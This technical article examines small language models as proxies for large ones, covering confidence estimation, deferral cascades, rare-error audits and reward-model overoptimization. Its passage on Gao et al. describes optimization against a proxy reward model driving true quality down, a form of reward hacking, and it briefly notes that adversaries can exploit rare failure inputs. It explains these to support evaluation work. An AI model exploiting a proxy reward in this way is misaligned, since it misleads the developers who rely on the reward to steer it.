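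The strongest evidence against small models catching up is that the gap remains after small and large models receive the same reasoning training. The models distilled from R1 learned from the same examples, yet the one with 32 billion parameters solved two and a half times as many AIME problems in a single attempt as the one with 1.5 billion. In Huang's experiments on invented tasks, only larger models learned to generalize addition, which requires a procedure as well as stored values.

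Both sides could be right about different problems. The 7-billion-parameter student reaches 95% of R1's score on MATH-500, so the reasoning those problems need evidently fits into a few billion parameters. Harder problems may need more skills, or longer chains of reasoning in which each step has to be more reliable.

A small model may fail to solve a difficult maths problem because the required technique appears in very few training documents, just as it may lack an obscure fact such as a person's birthplace. In that case, listing relevant techniques in the prompt should close most of the gap with the large model. The list would help much less if the large model is instead better at choosing and combining techniques that both models have learned. Fu's router experiment gives some support to the second explanation, since the small model solved almost as many AIME problems as the large one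 once the large one wrote a small share of the tokens. But some of those tokens may have supplied the missing technique.

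## Small models as stand-ins for a large model's beliefs

A small model can be a useful proxy for a large one without having all its knowledge. Someone might want to know what a large model would conclude about each of a million documents without paying to run it a million times, or how confident it is when its developer doesn't release its probabilities. A small model can often estimate either at low cost. But its estimates tend to be wrong where it lacks something the large model has, so good average accuracy is little help to a user who cares mostly about those cases.

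### The answer, its probability and whether it is right

A small model can estimate a large model's answer, the probability the large model gives that answer, or whether the answer is right. Suppose a large model gives a probability of 0.55 that an obscure chemist was born in Graz, but the chemist was born in Linz. A small model that has learned nothing about the chemist is unlikely to produce either "Graz" or 0.55. It may still predict that the large model is wrong, because it can detect that the name is obscure and that models often get such questions wrong.

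Two models can agree on answers without sharing the same confidence. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven models, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question they calculated a model's log-odds, ln(P(yes)/P(no)). In the median pair of models, one model's log-odds accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The team then took only the questions that both models got right, and looked separately at those whose answer was "yes" and those whose answer was "no". Within each group, the figure was only about 20%. Much of the 72% therefore came from both models leaning towards "yes" on the same questions and "no" on the others. If a small model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, the large model probably says "yes" too, but its probability could be 0.8 or 0.999. (Part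 of the drop is automatic, because log-odds vary less within such a narrow group of questions.)

Training after pretraining can change what a model says without changing what it predicts. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer most of the obscure questions in Li's test but may have stored many of the answers. Later training can also distort the model's probabilities. Luo, Wang and colleagues note in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* that pretrained models are typically well calibrated, while models with later training often give high confidence to wrong answers as well as right ones. A proxy might therefore match what the large model learned in pretraining but wrongly estimate its confidence after later training.

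### Llama 2's confidence in place of GPT-4's

Researchers often judge a confidence score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scores would give 50%. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model that is far too confident about everything can still have a high AUROC.

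In 2023 OpenAI did not reveal GPT-4's probabilities, so users who wanted to know how confident it was in an answer had to ask the model. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, tried using a weaker model's confidence instead. They kept GPT-4's answers to questions from 12 datasets, but scored each one by the probability that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave to its own answer to the same question.

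Llama 2's probabilities separated GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones about as well as GPT-4's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 65.7% against 65.0%. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 69.9%. GPT-4 had stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of the questions, and Llama 2's probabilities helped to rank those answers. The paper's better-known figures, 80.5% for stated confidence and 82.1% for Llama 2, measure GPT-4's accuracy on the answers with the highest confidence scores, averaged over the different shares of answers a user might keep. Random scores would get 73.5% on that measure, which is GPT-4's overall accuracy.

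The method works because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered 47% of the questions correctly, but its probabilities were about as useful as GPT-4's stated confidence. The larger version was a better proxy, and its pattern of right and wrong answers was closer to GPT-4's (a correlation of 0.39, versus 0.19 for the smaller version). But Llama 2 scored its own answer, which could differ from GPT-4's, so the method estimates whether GPT-4 is right and does not recover GPT-4's own probability.

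These models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because users can't see their probabilities. Stated confidence can also still be uninformative. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a narrow task, spotting a teenager's writing. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.12 with whether its answer was right, and three other models were more confident when they were wrong.

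### Predicting a stronger model's mistakes

A small model can help predict a stronger model's mistakes without answering the questions itself. In *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, on a small model's internal representations of questions to predict whether a stronger model would answer them correctly. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe had an AUROC of 83.4% on TriviaQA but only 64.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

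Lucky guesses on MMLU can explain only a little of this difference. Suppose the stronger model knows the answers to 80% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest. A quarter of its guesses are right, so a probe that told every guess from a known answer would still have an AUROC of 97%.

A more likely reason is that a trivia question's difficulty is easier to judge from its wording. If a question is about an obscure film, that alone suggests the stronger model will fail. But two physics problems can look almost alike even when one takes a single step to solve and the other takes five. Zhu and colleagues also found the method weaker on other tests that require a lot of reasoning.

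The same pattern appears with a different confidence score, the average log-probability of the tokens in a model's own answer. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this score on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The mean AUROC was 78% on TriviaQA and 68% on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten choices per question, which makes lucky guesses rarer.

Zhu's team found that a small model's size mattered less than how well its representations matched the large model's pattern of successes and failures, and larger small models did not always predict better. The probes also transferred poorly from one dataset to another, so a user would first need to collect the large model's results on the relevant kind of question.

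### Small models' estimates of their own reliability

A small model's estimate of its own reliability matters when a program has to decide whether to use its answer. In Nguyen's tests, asking the models whether they were confident gave a mean AUROC of 61% on MMLU-Pro and 70% on TriviaQA, which was worse than using their token probabilities.

Token probabilities may be useless for judging whether a much smaller model's answer is right. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that the average entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, was almost zero in 32 of 35 combinations of model and dataset. The models gave nearly all the probability to each token they wrote, whether the answer was right or wrong. Generating several answers to each question provided a usable signal but required more computation.

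Small models can also be poor at predicting their own success on longer tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing a command-line task before starting it. On the easier of two sets of tasks, two 9-billion-parameter models overestimated their success rates by 38 and 22 percentage points, compared with 13 for the much stronger GLM-5.2. On the harder set, all three overestimated by another two or three points. The two small models differed more from each other than the better one did from GLM-5.2, so training evidently matters as well as size.

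### Deferral and what it saves

In deferral, a small model answers every question first, and a program passes the question to a large model if the small one looks unreliable. Fu's router did this for single tokens, but most systems do it for whole questions. The average cost per question is

cost = cost of the small model + share deferred × cost of the large model

as Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, show for two models. Deferral costs less than always using the large model only if the share of questions that the small model keeps is greater than the ratio of its cost to the large model's.

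Suppose that a small model disagrees with a large one on 1,000 of 10,000 questions and that the large one costs 20 times as much to run. Lowering the confidence needed to keep the small model's answer saves money but misses more disagreements. The table shows three settings, with invented numbers that correspond to an AUROC of about 82% for detecting disagreements.

| Disagreements flagged | Agreements flagged by mistake | Questions deferred | Cost per question | Disagreements left |
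|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 15% | 4 | 4% |
| 80% | 30% | 35% | 8 | 2% |
| 95% | 60% | 63.5% | 13.7 | 0.5% |

At the cheapest setting, the program sends the large model 600 questions on which the two models disagree and 900 on which they agree. This leaves 400 disagreements and costs 1 + 0.15 × 20 = 4 per question, a fifth of the cost of always using the large model. Cutting the remaining disagreements to 200 doubles the cost to 8 per question.

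Some of the remaining disagreements don't lower accuracy. Suppose the large model is right in 600 of the original 1,000, the small one in 150 and neither in 250. If the flag catches 60% of each kind, the remaining 400 include 240 where only the large model is right and 60 where only the small one is. Accuracy is then 1.8 points below the large model's, compared with 4.5 points without deferral.

Deferral improves accuracy only where the small model is wrong and the large one is right. A confidence score that mainly detects hard questions will therefore waste money on questions that both models get wrong. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, expresses this in a formula. Averaged over every possible share of deferred questions, the gain in accuracy over deferring at random is

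gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − 0.5)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the small and large models. AUROC₁ measures how well the small model's confidence predicts whether the small model is right, and AUROC₂ measures how well that same confidence predicts whether the large model is right. Suppose the small model is right 70% of the time, the large model is right 85% of the time, and AUROC₁ is 80%. If the small model's confidence gives no information about whether the large model is right (AUROC₂ = 50%), the average gain is 6.3 points. If it predicts this as well as it predicts whether the small model is right (AUROC₂ = 80%), the gain falls to 2.5 points.

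The tendency that made Llama 2 a useful proxy for GPT-4's correctness therefore also makes deferral less useful. Even so, in Bouchard's experiments with eight models and five tests, the best two-model systems were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Adding a third model rarely helped.

Nguyen's results show how little a weak confidence score can add over deferring at random. The table gives average accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the three small models defer to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the questions they are least confident about. The last column gives the accuracy expected if the same share of questions were chosen at random.

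| Share deferred | Accuracy | Accuracy with random deferral |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 20% | 45.3% | 44.4% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 53.0% |
| 60% | 65.1% | 61.5% |
| 80% | 74.1% | 70.1% |
| 100% | 78.7% | 78.7% |

The score adds between one and four points, and most of the improvement comes from using the large model more. The small models also got nearly two thirds of these questions wrong, so few could safely be left to them.

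### Confident errors on rare facts

Deferral fails when a small model gives a wrong answer a high probability, which can easily happen with rare facts. For example, a small model asked where an obscure chemist was born may give a probability of 0.95 to the birthplace of a famous painter with the same name. A threshold low enough to keep the model's many correct answers at 0.95 will keep this wrong one too. Dou and colleagues point out more generally that no threshold separates confident errors from easy questions.

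Averaging over tokens can also hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose the small model writes a 20-token sentence, giving the birthplace a probability of 0.30 and every other token 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.93, so the answer looks reliable. A correct sentence with three harmless wording choices, each at 0.50, would score lower, at 0.89. Scoring by the least certain token would catch this error, but in Bouchard's tests that score worked slightly less well than the average on SimpleQA's short factual questions.

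These errors can become a larger share of those that remain. In the example above, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 disagreements concern rare facts, and that the flag catches 600 disagreements overall but only 10 of those 100. Rare facts then account for 90 of the remaining 400 disagreements, or 22.5%, up from 10%. The system is more accurate on average, but a larger share of its errors can't easily be spotted by either the user or the program.

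In Bouchard's experiments, two-model systems gained 6.2 to 8.2 points on SimpleQA, among the largest gains on any test, so the small models' confidence carried some information about which rare facts they lacked. But Li's test showed that small models rarely decline to answer when they lack such a fact, which is one reason to search for documents before every factual answer.

Dou's team offers a guarantee on the error rate, which works as follows for multiple-choice questions:

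1. Ask the small model each of a set of questions with known answers 16 times, and record how often it gives each answer.
2. Set a minimum frequency that the right answer reaches on, say, 95% of those questions.
3. For a new question, keep every answer that reaches this frequency. Accept the answer if only one remains, and otherwise defer.

With two models calibrated in this way, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most 10%, or 5% under an additional assumption. However, the guarantee applies only to the average over questions like those in the calibration set. If 3% of the questions concern rare facts, the system could get every one wrong and still meet the 5% limit.

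### When high average agreement misleads

Average agreement counts all disagreements equally, but their consequences may differ greatly. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 messages, of which a large model would mark 20 as emergencies. A small model marks only ten of those and agrees with the large model on everything else. The two models agree on 99.9% of messages, but the small one has missed half of the emergencies. A program that never marked any message as an emergency would agree with the large model on 99.8%.

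*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also points out that large-scale use can make low-probability events certain to happen eventually. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a harmful error, a service that gives a million answers a day has a 63% chance of at least one such error each day.

Agreement can fall sharply when users start asking different questions, even if neither model changes. Suppose a small model disagrees with a large one on 2% of routine questions and 40% of specialist ones. If 1% of questions are specialist, the models disagree on about 2.4% of all questions. If the specialist share rises to 30%, they disagree on 13.4%.

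Confidence scores can fail in the same way. Nguyen trained a classifier on MMLU-Pro questions to predict when a small model would succeed. Its AUROC was 66% on new questions from that exam but only 55% on TriviaQA, close to guessing, because it had learned which topics were easy on the exam. The models' own token probabilities held up much better. Wu and Hilton (2024) warn in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a shift in inputs can also be deliberate, since someone looking for a model's weaknesses can make common the inputs that were extremely rare in testing.

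### Searching with a proxy selects its errors

A proxy is least reliable when used to search for extreme cases. Suppose the large model would classify 100 of a million documents as important. A small model correctly marks 90 of those and wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 documents. It agrees with the large model on 99.9% of all documents, but 92% of the ones it marks are mistakes, and these make up nearly all of its errors.

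The same thing happens when a developer trains a model to score highly with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated the scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on answer pairs labelled by that model. They then searched for answers that the proxies scored highly, either by picking the best of n candidates or by reinforcement learning. As the search went on, the proxy's score kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell.

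For picking the best of n, the true score followed the formula

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original ones. The KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 gives a d of 2.4 and the best of 60,000 gives 3.2. The coefficient α describes how quickly the true score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. The true score peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β. Larger proxies had a smaller β. If β halves and α stays the same, the user can search twice as far in d before the true score falls, and the best achievable score doubles.

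Random error explains part of this. Suppose that true scores and a small proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. An answer that the proxy rates 4 points above average has an expected true score only 2 points above average, because the other 2 points are expected to be error. With a larger proxy whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same rating implies an expected true score 3.2 points above average.

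Random error of this kind reduces the gain but can't turn it into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training examples. If longer answers were usually better in those examples, the proxy may learn to reward length, and the search then finds answers that are far too long.

In these experiments, a proxy's average performance was still informative about its robustness to a search. Gao's team found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or more training data. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

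More recent work with larger models shows that the benefit of extra data grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and used the proxies to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. For all three sizes, the largest improvement in the true score grew roughly as the square root of log M. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the improvement by only 40%.

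In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the amount of data or the extent of the search, whichever is smaller, limits the improvement. Searching further than the data supports therefore does not help and may do harm. They recommend letting the KL divergence grow only in line with log M.

A user can avoid much of the problem by checking the selected cases with the large model. In the document example, the large model would need to read only the 1,090 marked documents, rather than the full million, to pick out the 90 important ones. It would still not find the ten that the small model missed.

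### How many questions an audit needs

Before relying on a proxy, a user can run both models on a random sample of questions and count the serious failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, this chance must be at most 5% when p is 0.0001:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

For 95% confidence, the audit therefore needs about 30,000 queries to the large model with no failures. For 99% confidence, it needs about 46,000, also with no failures. With one failure, the user needs about 47,400 queries for 95% confidence, and with two failures, about 63,000.

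A system that meets the standard can still fail this audit. If its true failure rate is one in 100,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 questions. Judging the results can also be difficult. If a failure means a departure from the large model's answer, the user can compare the two models' answers, but if it means a false answer, someone has to know the truth.

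The clinic needs a larger sample if the limit applies only to a rare kind of question. To show with 95% confidence that the small model misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, the clinic would have to test it on 299 emergencies and find no misses. If one message in 500 is an emergency, that takes about 150,000 randomly chosen messages, unless the clinic has another reliable way of finding emergencies.

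Using the small model's confidence to choose which questions to check doesn't reduce the number of queries needed by much. Suppose it flags 1% of questions as risky and the user sends all of those to the large model. The other 99% could still contain failures that the small model is confident about, and showing that these make up less than one in 10,000 of all questions takes about 29,700 queries.

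Importance sampling can do better in some cases. The auditor tests more of the inputs that seem likely to cause a failure, then gives each result a lower weight to correct for this. Wu and Hilton used it on very small language models to estimate the probabilities of outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Ordinary sampling with 65,536 runs of the model would almost never have produced any of these outputs. Importance sampling gave much more informative estimates and also did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs.

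But the method has to find some failures first. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that for the rarest outputs, the search often finds no input that triggers them, so the estimate falls to zero. An auditor could mistake that zero for evidence of safety. Any audit, however large, also covers only the mix of questions the auditor sampled from.

### Which uses the evidence supports

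Good evidence supports using a small model for routine questions and passing uncertain ones to a large model, as long as the user tests the system on the right kind of question. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) describes such systems for grading students' work, which cost 76% less than always using the large model with Claude models, 49% less with GPT models and 81% less with Gemini models. The researchers looked for settings that kept kappa, a measure of agreement in grading, within 0.02 of the large model's score. They chose these settings on the test data, so the savings may be slightly optimistic.

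A small model can also reduce the number of answers needed from a large model to estimate its average error rate. *CELEUS* (2026) combines the large model's results on some questions with a smaller model's scores on the rest, for example using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to help evaluate the 70-billion-parameter one. A simple version measures the small model's error rate on a very large set of questions, runs both models on a random sample, and adjusts the small model's rate by the average difference between the two models' errors on that sample. Suppose the large model is wrong on 20% of questions, only the large model is wrong on 4%, and only the small model is wrong on another 4%. The difference between their errors has a variance of 0.08, compared with 0.16 for the large model's errors alone, so the same precision requires half as many answers from the large model.

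There is also fairly good evidence that a small model can rank questions by how likely a large model is to get them wrong, and can narrow down a large collection before the large model checks the results. The small model doesn't need to know the answers for either use.

There is much less support for treating a small model's probability as the large model's own, because even models that agree on the answer often differ in confidence. Distillation might bring their probabilities closer, but student models often differ from their teachers too, so a user would have to measure directly how closely the probabilities match.

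Models that give the same answer may have reached it for different reasons. Chlenski and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from their prompts and recorded how much each model's log-odds changed. In the median pair, one model's changes accounted for only 45% of the variation in the other's, and the figure fell to 17% when they removed single words. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time on the third of questions where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, but only 47% of the time on the others.

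A small model is also a poor independent check on a large one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if both are fairly accurate. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Most of these comparisons are between models from different developers, and a student trained on a large model's outputs may share even more of its errors. Shared errors help a small model predict what the large one will say, but they also mean that its agreement adds little evidence that the answer is true.
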